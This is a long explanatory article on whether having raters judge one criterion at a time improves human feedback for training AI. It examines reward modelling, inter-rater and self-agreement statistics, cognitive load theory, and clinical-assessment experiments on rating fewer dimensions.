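# Does rating one criterion at a time improve human feedback for training AI?

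## Ways of asking a rater, and what makes feedback good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, as with tactful refusals or useful medical advice. These people, called raters or annotators, usually read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. This is an overall judgment, in which the rater weighs an answer's different qualities and gives a single verdict. Developers can also split the judgment by asking a rater to score each criterion separately, such as accuracy or tone, or to work through a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points or weights. Supporters of split feedback expect it to be more consistent and accurate, largely because a narrow question puts less load on working memory. Testing this takes some care, because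 "splitting" covers several different changes to the rater's task and "better feedback" can mean at least five things.

### From judgments to a training signal

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each output a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these new answers, so any mistake the reward model learned from its raters spreads to all of them.

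A reward model's scores can be used to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal details from earlier conversations, gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*)). R is the reward model's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

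In one example, a 35-year-old man with a cough, a runny nose, a slight fever and mild aches asks a chatbot what to do. Two possible answers both recommend rest, fluids and steam, but answer A adds paracetamol if the fever passes 100°F, and answer B adds five days of antibiotics. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) developed both treatments with two practising physicians in India for *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. Answer A follows clinical guidelines, while answer B follows common local practice, though antibiotics do nothing for a cold.

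A rater who prefers B overall produces a single label, B over A, with no reason attached. Perhaps B looked more thorough, or perhaps the rater believes in antibiotics. The reward model gets the same label either way. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer in such data is only the better of those on offer in the rater's eyes, and need not be correct. Now suppose the same rater has to score each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria and, looking at accuracy alone, remembers that antibiotics do not work on viruses. The (invented) scores might look like this:

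| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Supporters of splitting hope for this result. The rater had a doubt about B that showed in the answer to the separate question but not in the overall verdict.

### Four design choices

The move from the single label to the table changed several things at once, and they are separable.

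One difference between rating methods is how many questions the rater answers. Listing several criteria in the instructions does not split the feedback if the rater still gives one overall verdict. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations of veiled misogyny, asked annotators which explanation was better overall and told them to consider correctness, clarity, usefulness and whether it avoided invented claims. The annotators weighed these criteria in their heads and gave a single verdict.

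When there are several questions, the study designer also has to decide whether raters see them together or one at a time. Answering four questions on one screen is a different task from making four separate passes through the answers, or from judging one criterion while three other raters judge the rest. Order matters too, because raters who have just chosen an answer may be more inclined to call it accurate. In a small human check for *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters gave an overall preference before they answered questions about particular attributes, and the study lists possible anchoring from that order among its limitations.

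Raters can score one output from 1 to 5, or compare two on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary data. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed more when comparing than when scoring. This choice is separate from whether to split the criteria, since a rater can compare two answers on accuracy alone or give one answer a single overall score.

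Finally, either the rater or a formula has to combine the parts. With equal weights, Answer A in the table above wins by 17 points to 14. If completeness and clarity count three times as much as the other two criteria, B wins by 34 to 31 on the same scores. The designer can set the weights in advance or estimate them from data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* estimated the weights from data. People gave only overall preferences, an automatic evaluator scored the paired answers on features such as memory relevance, and a regression found the weights that best predicted people's choices.

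Rubric scores therefore usually differ from ordinary overall preferences in at least three ways: how many questions raters answer, whether they score responses or compare them, and who or what combines the criteria into an overall judgment. If the rubric does better, that result alone does not show which difference was responsible.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of feedback quality is how often two raters make the same judgment. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) cite earlier agreement rates of 73–77% for comparisons of text summaries and 63% for comparisons of chatbot answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. Raw percentages make raters look more reliable than they are, because two people who ignored what they were rating would still agree some of the time.

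Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than luck. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs, each picks the longer answer 80 times, and they agree on 76 pairs. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck divided by the most possible beyond luck. Here it is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If each rater had picked the longer answer half the time, they would agree on only 50% of pairs by luck, and the same 76% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

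Kappa's correction for chance agreement behaves oddly when nearly every item deserves the same label. Two annotators checking material for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments about whether a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. On another question they agreed on all 400, but kappa was undefined because both gave every item the same label, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

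For numerical scores, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs, rather than from some raters being stricter than others or from chance inconsistency in a rater's scores. Broukhim and colleagues had people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. Among those who read the answers, the coefficient was 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine. Averaging raises reliability because raters' individual quirks partly cancel. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so three raters at 0.24 reach about 0.49 and nine reach 0.74. A report of "good reliability" therefore means little without the number of raters.

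Asking a narrower question sometimes improves agreement between raters. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, kappa for the overall preference was 0.29 in Italian and 0.33 in English, compared with 0.42 to 0.71 for faithfulness, a single criterion. But the study had only two annotators, both of them among its authors, and picking a favourite explanation is a different task from checking faithfulness. Raters can also agree very little on a single criterion. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers judged stories on separate qualities, and the reliability of their averaged judgments ranged from 0.62 for empathy down to 0.12 for narrative complexity.

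### Agreement with oneself

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, but that doesn't explain why a rater would disagree with their own earlier judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, with the same answers on screen and their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. They did so in 73.9% of the cases where they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better".

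The participants were judging replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain the result. But the sample is small. The 68% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even before accounting for the fact that it comes from only ten people, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching from a preference to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. The researchers still took the gap seriously enough to test their reward model only on the clear preferences.

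*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were overall, in form and in meaning, on a five-point scale. In a still smaller retest, annotators repeated 24 judgments of each type after a delay. They gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. These differences of two or three judgments are too small to support a conclusion. Agreement between annotators followed a different pattern, with ratings correlating at 0.69 for form, 0.47 for overall similarity and 0.45 for meaning.

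### Accuracy, coverage and cost

Accuracy is how well ratings match a standard set independently of the raters. Low agreement limits accuracy. When a question has one right answer and two judgments of it conflict, at most one is right, so judgments that agree 68% of the time can be right at most 84% of the time on average. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because people can agree on the wrong answer.

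Raghunath and colleagues showed 100 people on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache, and asked whose advice they would accept. Overall, 54% mostly chose the chatbot that broke clinical guidelines, not distinguishable from an even split. Among the 50 participants whose schooling had ended by grade 12, however, 72% did. Two people drawn from that group would prefer the same chatbot about six times in ten, not far below the agreement rates in ordinary preference data, and nearly nine in ten of those agreements would be on the chatbot that broke the guidelines. One participant explained that "Antibiotics are a guarantee". This group's choices are a fine record of what advice they would accept, but they rank the chatbots wrongly on medical accuracy. Recruiting more raters from the same group would only make that error look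 more certain.

Asking a separate question about accuracy may not fix this, because it can direct raters' attention to what they know but can't supply knowledge they lack. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted AI-written medical answers into high and low accuracy. Lay participants then rated answers on separate scales, including validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and scored the low-accuracy answers about as highly as answers written by doctors.

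A set of criteria can also leave out something that matters. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three AI systems. The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and their scores differed clearly between systems. The laypeople scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how easy the advice was to act on, and rated all three systems about equally well. Both the raters and the criteria differed, so the study doesn't show which caused the gap. Still, a form with only the lay criteria would give raters nowhere to record that Answer B prescribes a useless drug. When giving an overall judgment, a rater can consider something the form's designer forgot.

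Readers in the study by Broukhim and colleagues spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair, so nine raters need about twelve minutes in total to judge one pair with fairly good reliability. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI judge, a language model that does the rater's job. Money spent on extra questions can't be spent on extra raters. By the averaging formula, going from one rater to four raises reliability from 0.24 to 0.56. If a form with four criteria takes four times as long as an overall verdict, one rater using the form has to achieve a reliability above 0.56 for it to be a better use of the money than four raters giving overall verdicts.

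### Whether there is a preference to measure

Preference data are only as good as the preferences behind them, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none. They treat annotation as a social-science measurement problem. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may answer almost at random when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes and distinguish them from genuine preferences, from artifacts of a misread task, and from constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever happens to stand out.

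Their main evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, 136 differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. There is nothing in the greeting to have a preference about, but the same reader could find the second reply balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 inconsistencies on strictly identical items as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They sorted these by hand, from cases already selected for inconsistency, so the proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general.

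Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors need not average out. In their second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful by about 13 points out of 100, and errors that lean one way do not cancel. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, although the researchers leave open whether this would improve a reward model. They also accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences.

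For answers with mixed strengths and weaknesses, they recommend collecting separate ratings on specific dimensions, so that the verdict depends less on which quality the rater happened to notice. Their experiments dealt with repetition and wording and did not test that advice. They also point out that retesting annotators cannot reveal when two of them interpret a criterion differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can apply that reading consistently for months and score perfectly on self-agreement, even though they are rating different qualities.

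## Cognitive load and the case for splitting judgments

People who favour rating one quality at a time often argue that a rater who weighs two answers on accuracy, completeness, clarity and safety together must hold more in memory than anyone can manage. The idea comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and his collaborators began developing in the 1980s to explain why some ways of teaching work better than others. The theory is about students learning new material, so it needs some adapting to apply to raters, and parts of it count against splitting judgments.

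### Working memory and interacting elements

Working memory holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design* (Paas, Renkl and Sweller, 2003) suggests that it may hold no more than two or three new items when those items interact. People compensate by storing familiar combinations as single units, called schemas, in long-term memory, which has no known limit. For example, a fluent reader takes in the word "dog" as one item, while a child learning to read has to process three letters.

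In cognitive load theory, an element is anything a person has to process, and element interactivity is the degree to which a task's elements have to be considered at the same time to make sense. The symbols of the periodic table are hard to learn because there are many of them, but they never put much in working memory at once, since a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Paas and colleagues point out that when someone edits a photo, colour tone, darkness and contrast affect one another, so the editor has to consider them together.

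Researchers measure a task's cognitive load by counting the elements a person must consider together. In *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, Sweller (1994) counted five for a student learning to turn *a*/*b* = *c* into *a* = *cb*. The student multiplies the left side by *b*, does the same to the right side, gets *ab*/*b* = *cb*, cancels the *b*s on the left, and gets *a* = *cb*. None of these elements has much point without the others. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) counted 28 elements in the same problem because they included individual symbols and operations. In both papers, the count is one for someone who knows algebra well.

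The number therefore depends on who is doing the task and on how finely the analyst divides it. Chen and colleagues call their counts estimates and say that small differences between them are unlikely to show up in experiments, which is why most studies compare tasks with very different counts. Most of the worked counts also come from well-structured tasks such as mathematics, as they acknowledge, and judging a chatbot's medical advice is not a well-structured task.

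Cognitive load has two sources. Intrinsic load comes from the interacting elements of the task, and it changes only if the task changes or the person learns more. Extraneous load comes from how the task is presented. When a geometry lesson has its explanation printed below the diagram, students have to search for each angle the text mentions. Chen and colleagues count about eight elements for one such layout, and perhaps only two when the steps appear on the diagram.

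Raters also face extraneous load, for example when the guidelines are in another window or when two long answers are stacked so that comparing them requires scrolling. A better interface can fix this without changing the question. Splitting a judgment into criteria is more drastic because it lowers intrinsic load by giving the rater a different, simpler question.

### Counting the elements in a comparison

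The two answers to the man with a cold, one recommending paracetamol if his fever rises and the other antibiotics, allow a rough count of the elements in a comparison. Suppose a rater compares them on four criteria. Each standing, meaning how well one answer does on one criterion, counts as one element. So does each difference between the two answers' standings on a criterion, and so does the trade-off that turns the differences into a verdict.

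| | Standings | Differences | Trade-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall comparison on four criteria | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Comparison on one criterion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With *n* criteria, an overall comparison involves 3*n* + 1 elements. A comparison on one criterion involves three, however many other criteria there are.

Splitting the judgment into four comparisons removes hardly any of the work, because the total falls only from 13 elements to 12. But the rater deals with just three elements at a time. The element removed is the trade-off between criteria, which the verdict depends on. With the invented scores for these two answers, changing the weights was enough to change the winner.

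Someone still has to decide how much completeness is worth a given amount of safety. If the rater doesn't, the person who writes the formula for combining the scores does, often before seeing either answer. This may be an improvement, since the designer can take time to choose the weights and apply them to every pair alike. But it also means the rater's load is lighter partly because someone else is doing the hardest part of the job.

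Counting the trade-off as one element also gives a low estimate of the load. A careful rater might consider how much each of the four criteria matters in this case, and counting those four weights separately would bring the total to at least 16. But no trade-off is needed when one answer is better on every criterion, because that answer wins under any positive weights, and a rater may see this at a glance. The argument from cognitive load is therefore strongest when each answer is better on some criteria.

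### What happens to elements in isolation

Cognitive load theorists also split complex material into parts, but they warn that this limits understanding. Paas and colleagues hold that a student can learn interacting elements one at a time but will not understand them until working memory processes them together. Leaving some elements out makes the task manageable but prevents full understanding. In the algebra example, a student can learn separately that the *b*s cancel and that both sides of an equation must get the same treatment, but must consider both together to understand why anyone would multiply by *b*.

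*Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) describes a 2002 experiment in which Pollock and colleagues gave some learners the isolated elements of very complex material, followed by the full material with all its connections. Others received the full material twice. The learners who started with the parts did better, apparently because the full version overwhelmed the others both times. Theorists call this the isolated elements effect.

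The result supports split feedback only as a first stage, because everyone in the successful group then went on to the full material, where they learned how the parts fitted together. The closest equivalent for a rater would be to score each criterion and then give an overall verdict with those scores in view. A rater who only scores the criteria skips the second stage. Adding up the scores doesn't replace it, because a weighted sum treats each criterion's contribution as fixed, even where the value of one depends on another.

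The warning complicates the argument for splitting, because splitting seems safest where raters need it least. When criteria are mostly unrelated, as with factual accuracy and spelling, a rater loses nothing by judging them separately, but could also have considered them in turn during an overall judgment without much strain. Closely entangled criteria put more strain on the rater, but more is also lost by separating them. Splitting looks most promising in between, when raters can judge each criterion alone but struggle to balance the results. Even then, it depends on someone choosing suitable weights.

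### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument from cognitive load to better training data has six premises:

1. Overall judgments overload working memory.
2. Judging a single criterion reduces the load.
3. Lower load makes ratings more consistent and more accurate.
4. A criterion score reflects that criterion, rather than the rater's general impression of the answer.
5. Raters can judge the criteria apart, and the criteria together cover what matters.
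6. Aggregation, the rule that combines the scores, restores the verdict the developer wanted.

The argument depends on all six. If the last one fails, raters could produce accurate and repeatable scores on every criterion and the formula could still rank the wrong answer first. If the fifth fails, the form may have no place to record the most important fault.

Splitting could also work for reasons unrelated to load. A rater asked about accuracy may check something they would otherwise have skipped. A written definition of "helpful" may stop two raters from using the word in different senses. So an experiment in which split feedback beats overall verdicts does not by itself confirm the first two premises. To test them, researchers need to measure load, or at least vary the number of criteria while holding everything else constant, as some experiments in clinical assessment have tried to do.

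### Do overall judgments overload raters?

The total of 13 elements exceeds a capacity of two or three, but it assumes that a rater holds everything in mind at once, and someone reading text at a desk doesn't need to. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, argues that people without time pressure do the parts of a task in sequence and write things down, which avoids overload at any one moment. Experiments on cognitive load often prevent both, creating a time pressure that ordinary learners don't face. De Jong gives flying a fighter plane as an example of a task where the limit does apply.

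Working through the criteria in sequence reduces how much a rater must hold in mind at once. A rater can compare the two answers on accuracy, which takes three elements, and carry forward only the difference. By the fourth criterion, the rater is holding three earlier differences and the three elements of the current comparison, which makes six. The final weighing takes five, the four differences and the trade-off. The peak is therefore six, less than half the original figure, and notes would lower it further. Six is still more than two or three, but the count depends so much on the counting rule that this gap is too small to prove an overload.

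Defenders of the theory accept much of this. Chen and colleagues name writing down elements as one way to reduce load. Sweller (2023) observes in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory* that people can return to a written text, whereas listeners have to remember what a speaker has just said. On this reasoning, overload is a greater concern for raters who listen to spoken answers, or who rush because they earn a fixed amount per item.

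Some evidence suggests that combining comparisons is the most demanding step. Sweller's 1994 paper cites experiments by Halford, Maybery and Bain in which people learned that *a* is larger than *b* and *b* is larger than *c*, and then had to say which was largest. The researchers measured load by giving participants a second task at the same time, on the principle that performance on it suffers when the main task takes up more capacity. The results supported their prediction that load would peak when participants put the two statements together. A rater who combines four differences into a verdict is doing something similar. But load can peak without exceeding a person's capacity, and researchers have no agreed way to tell when someone is overloaded.

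This last problem is one of de Jong's main criticisms. The most common measure of load in education research is a single question about mental effort, originally on a nine-point scale. Other researchers have used five, seven, ten or a hundred points, and some ask about difficulty instead of effort, which can give the opposite result. De Jong compares two studies with seven-point scales. The best-performing condition in one had an average load of around 3, while the worst-performing condition in the other had an average of 2.5. A score of 3 evidently means different things in different studies, and no point on the scale marks the limit of working memory. If raters reported a load of 6 for overall judgments and 4 for single criteria, that would be evidence that rating single criteria reduced their load, but 6 might still have been well within their capacity.

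Sweller and colleagues defend the effort question as sensitive to small differences and no less valid than physiological measures. They also list open problems, such as how time spent on a task affects the answer and whether people need a baseline before they start rating. Studies that asked once at the end got higher figures than studies that averaged ratings taken during the task. Sweller and colleagues also concede that many of the theory's earlier experiments never measured load directly. Researchers predicted that a teaching method would reduce load and took better test results as support. Applying this reasoning to raters would be circular, because if better ratings are the only evidence that load fell, the fall in load can't be used to explain the improvement.

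De Jong has a related complaint about definitions. At the time, theorists recognised a third type, germane load, which was the effort of learning itself. This let the theory fit any result, because a heavy load could be called germane if students learned more and extraneous if they learned less. Sweller wrote in 2023 that germane load no longer counts as an independent source of load, because it had generated no experimental effects of its own.

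Sweller also argues that failed experiments have improved the theory. Early studies found that students learned algebra better from worked examples than from solving the same problems, but for several years his group could not get the same result in geometry or physics. They eventually blamed the layout, which separated diagrams from explanations. When they combined the two, the advantage of worked examples appeared. The revised theory could have failed that test, so de Jong's charge that it can explain anything is too strong here. His charge applies better to element counts, which analysts can adjust after seeing the results. Counts also miss some of what makes a task hard. De Jong cites a study in which children struggled more with one version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, than with another that took the same number of moves.

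A deeper difficulty is that cognitive load theory is about learning, and its experiments mostly measure what people can do after a task rather than how well they do the task itself. In the experiments that started the theory, which Sweller and his colleagues published in 1982, students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. Alternating the two solved every puzzle. Most students solved the puzzles with little difficulty, but very few noticed the rule. Sweller's explanation is that choosing the next move left no working memory free for comparing it with earlier ones.

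The load in that experiment seems to have impaired learning but not performance. A developer who collects ratings wants performance, and whether the rater learns anything is mostly irrelevant, so findings about poor learning under load don't show that verdicts suffer. They do suggest a subtler risk, that a rater might likewise produce verdicts easily without ever noticing a tendency to favour the longer answer. This is a guess by analogy and would need testing on raters.

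The first premise is plausible for long answers with mixed strengths, especially if raters are in a hurry. As a general claim about overall judgments, it goes well beyond the evidence from cognitive load research.

### Does a single criterion reduce the load?

The second premise is easier to defend because it requires only a difference in load, not a fixed limit. By the count above, a comparison on one criterion involves three elements, while an overall comparison done in sequence peaks at six. Other things being equal, the narrower question should be easier.

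Splitting a judgment may not reduce the rater's load, because some criteria are hard to judge even on their own. To judge whether advice to take antibiotics is accurate, a layperson has to consider whether the illness is caused by a virus, whether antibiotics act on viruses, and whether they might prevent some complication. These questions bear on each other, so judging accuracy alone can be complex. A rater asked only for an overall preference might skip that judgment and choose the answer that looks more thorough. Asking that rater a separate question about accuracy would increase the load, but it might also produce a better rating by making the rater think harder.

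The form's layout also matters, because a rater who sees four questions on one page can still keep the whole comparison in mind while answering each. Making a separate pass through the answers for each criterion forces a narrower focus but requires more reading. A developer could also give each criterion to a different person. Sweller and colleagues describe a partial parallel in research on group learning. Groups learned more efficiently than individuals when the task imposed a high load, because members could share it, but individuals did better on easy tasks because coordinating with others takes effort. Raters who score separate criteria don't need to coordinate, but none of them weighs the two answers as a whole.

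How much splitting helps depends on how heavy the cognitive load was to begin with. Paas and colleagues say that designs for reducing load have little or no effect when element interactivity is low. Splitting should therefore help little with pairs in which one answer is plainly better. It should also help people who know the subject less, because they already treat many elements as one.

Help of this kind can even make experts do worse. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2017) reviews studies in which a teaching method that helped beginners stopped helping, or became a hindrance, as they learned more. For example, trainee technicians at first learned better from diagrams with explanatory text than from diagrams alone, but after further training they did better without the text. The paper's explanation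 is that people who already understand something have to reconcile their own knowledge with guidance they don't need, which adds elements to the task.

A study of accountancy students by Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller comes closest to the question of splitting judgments. Students who knew less benefited more when the material was first presented as isolated elements, while those who knew more benefited more from seeing the elements interact. The researchers argue that the connections imposed little load on the more knowledgeable students, and that removing them only hindered learning.

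If raters behave like these students, splitting should help laypeople most and might hinder experts. A physician may recognise "antibiotics for a cold" as a single familiar mistake that settles the comparison. On a form with four scores, the physician has to divide that judgment between accuracy and safety. But the studies measured learning, so this is only a prediction about raters. Expertise is also specific to a subject, and the same physician may be a beginner at weighing clarity against completeness in a chatbot's reply.

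Laypeople have the most cognitive load to shed, but reducing it does not give them the knowledge to judge whether antibiotics work on a cold. The lay participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues used separate scales and still failed to mark down the inaccurate answers. The raters likely to gain most from narrower questions may therefore be the least able to answer those that require specialist knowledge.

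## Rating fewer dimensions at a time: experiments in clinical assessment

Clinical examiners do much the same job as people who rate AI outputs. An examiner watches a trainee treat a patient and scores the performance on several qualities, which educators call dimensions. Walter Tavares and Kevin Eva ran three experiments, two of them with other colleagues, that varied how many dimensions each examiner scored.

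All three used nine-minute videos of the same simulated emergency. A paramedic candidate treats a mannequin that goes into cardiac arrest whatever the candidate does, while two actors playing first responders make the task harder. The candidates had no script, so some did much better than others. Raters scored them from 1 (unsafe) to 7 (exceptional).

### Two dimensions against seven

*The Impact of Mental Workload on Rater Performance and Behaviour* (Tavares, 2014) describes the first experiment, in which 44 senior students rated three candidates. Half used a form with seven dimensions: situation awareness, history gathering, patient assessment, decision making, resource utilisation, communication and procedural skill. The other half scored only history gathering and procedural skill. On those two dimensions, the reliability of a single rater was 0.70 with the short form and 0.45 with the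 long one.

Raters with the short form also told all three candidates apart, while those with the long form could not reliably separate the best candidate from the middle one. For procedural skill, long-form raters gave these two candidates 4.64 and 4.43, while short-form raters gave them 5.63 and 4.75. But these gains cover only the two dimensions that both groups scored, and the short form did not measure the other five.

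Tavares, Ginsburg and Eva (2016) repeated the comparison in *Selecting and Simplifying* with 85 experienced faculty examiners, who might cope with seven dimensions better than students. On the same two dimensions, the reliability of the average of ten raters was 0.56 with the short form and 0.42 with the long one. These figures look similar to the students' but aren't directly comparable, because they describe a ten-rater average. For a single rater, reliability was 0.11 with the short form and 0.07 with the long one.

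Variation from raters and chance was about as large for the experienced examiners as for the students, but the examiners saw far smaller differences between their three candidates. This lowered their reliability, which is the share of variation that comes from differences between candidates. Reliability was higher on the short form than on the long one because the estimated variation between candidates nearly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.17 squared scale points. The examiners' scores for each candidate were no closer together, since variation from raters and chance also rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.36. An estimate based on three candidates is imprecise, so this experiment gives only weak support to the claim that rating fewer dimensions improves agreement.

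### What raters noticed

The 2016 experiment has stronger evidence on what raters noticed. As they watched, raters named aloud each relevant behaviour, the dimension it belonged to and whether it counted for or against the candidate. Two experienced raters had listed the behaviours that could be observed across the three videos. They found 106 for procedural skill and 40 for history gathering, or about one every eleven seconds.

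Examiners with the short form named 36.2% of the procedural behaviours, compared with 23.5% for those with the long form. For history gathering, the figures were 38.6% and 24.0%. That is about 18 behaviours per video compared with 11 or 12, and the confidence intervals do not overlap on either dimension. Among the students, the short form roughly doubled the share of behaviours named, although the list for students contained only behaviours that at least two participants had mentioned.

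These counts are cleaner evidence than the reliability figures. Each count comes from a single rater, both groups are compared on the same two dimensions, and the result doesn't depend on how much the candidates differed. In the 2016 experiment, the counts also come closer to measuring accuracy, because the experienced raters' list gives a standard for what was in the video. An examiner who doesn't notice that a candidate skipped a step can't mark the candidate down for it. Students who used the short form still had higher counts when Tavares gave credit for behaviours assigned to the wrong dimension, so misfiling doesn't explain the gap.

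The counts may not capture everything the raters noticed, because those with the long form had five more dimensions to talk about in the same nine minutes. They may have seen behaviours that they had no time to mention. They may also have noticed just as much in total, spread over seven dimensions. The result shows that raters report more about a quality when they have fewer others to report on, but it doesn't establish that they see more.

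Interviews with the 43 examiners who used the long form suggest why they disagreed. One said, "I found that I just stuck to a few certain categories." Another, when overwhelmed, looked only for what was obvious. Examiners in effect shortened the seven-part form themselves, and they differed in which dimensions they treated as important, so two people using the same form could be scoring different things. A designer who shortens the form at least makes everyone attend to the same qualities.

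### Dividing a form among three raters

A form that leaves out five of seven dimensions is little use to an examiner who needs all of them. Tavares, Sadowski and Eva (2018), in *Asking for Less and Getting More*, tried to keep full coverage by dividing the dimensions among raters. They recruited 87 paramedic educators to rate four candidates on six dimensions, leaving out situation awareness. Twenty-three educators used the whole form, and the rest each used one of three forms with two dimensions. The researchers then randomly grouped one rater from each short form into sets of three, and each set produced one "full score" covering all six dimensions. They repeated the matching 15 times.

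Inter-rater reliability across the six dimensions was 0.58 for people who used the whole form. For the combined scores it averaged 0.79 and never fell below 0.74. The average score for each candidate hardly changed, differing by at most 0.2 points.

This comparison is flawed because it compares a single rater with three, and averaging raters improves reliability by itself. The averaging formula used earlier, called the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts by how much. A reliability of 0.58 means that 58% of the variation in scores reflects differences between candidates and 42% is error. Averaging three interchangeable raters leaves the 58 unchanged and cuts the 42 to a third, or 14, so the new reliability is 58/(58 + 14), or about 0.81.

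Pooling three people's ratings could therefore explain the whole rise to 0.79, even if narrowing their focus had no effect. The 0.81 is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that each person fills in the whole form, and here each filled in a third.

It is also unclear how much pooling affected the reported figure, because the paper does not give the formula. In the two earlier experiments, inter-rater reliability was calculated for scores on a single dimension. If the 2018 figure was too, pooling could not have raised it, because each dimension's score still came from one person, and narrower focus becomes a better explanation. If it was calculated for the total across six dimensions, pooling could explain most or all of the gain. The reliability result therefore does not isolate the effect of load.

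Under either interpretation, someone with three raters has the same two options. Each rater can fill in the whole form, for a predicted reliability of 0.81, or each can fill in a different third, for an observed reliability of 0.79. The earlier experiments allow a similar comparison. Averaging *k* raters multiplies the ratio of real differences to error, *r*/(1 − *r*), by *k*. Dividing the short form's ratio by the long form's therefore gives the number of long-form raters needed to match the short form's reliability.

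| Experiment | Dimensions covered by the figures | Reliability, long form | Reliability, two dimensions each | Long-form raters needed to match | Short-form raters needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2014 | 2 shared, out of 7 | 0.45 | 0.70 | about 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Examiners, 2016 | 2 shared, out of 7 | 0.42 (ten raters) | 0.56 (ten raters) | about 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Educators, 2018 | all 6 | 0.58 | 0.79 (three raters combined) | about 2.7 | 3 |

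In each row, fewer people are needed to match the short form's reliability using the full form than to cover every dimension using short forms. So for the same number of viewings, these experiments give no reason to think that dividing the form yields more reliable scores than having everyone fill in all of it. The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent, because averaging can't remove errors they share. It also assumes that the gain on two dimensions would carry over to the other five. With three or four candidates per experiment, the difference between 2.7 and 3 means little. Short forms are quicker to fill in, but raters have to watch the nine-minute video either way.

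Dividing the form did produce more feedback for the candidates. Three raters with short forms made a total of 42.9 comments per candidate, compared with 27.7 from one person using the whole form. Adding up three people's comments is less of a problem here because only one person commented on each dimension in both conditions. On average, raters made four to five comments per dimension with the whole form and six to nine with the short forms. False claims made up 3.2% of comments in both groups.

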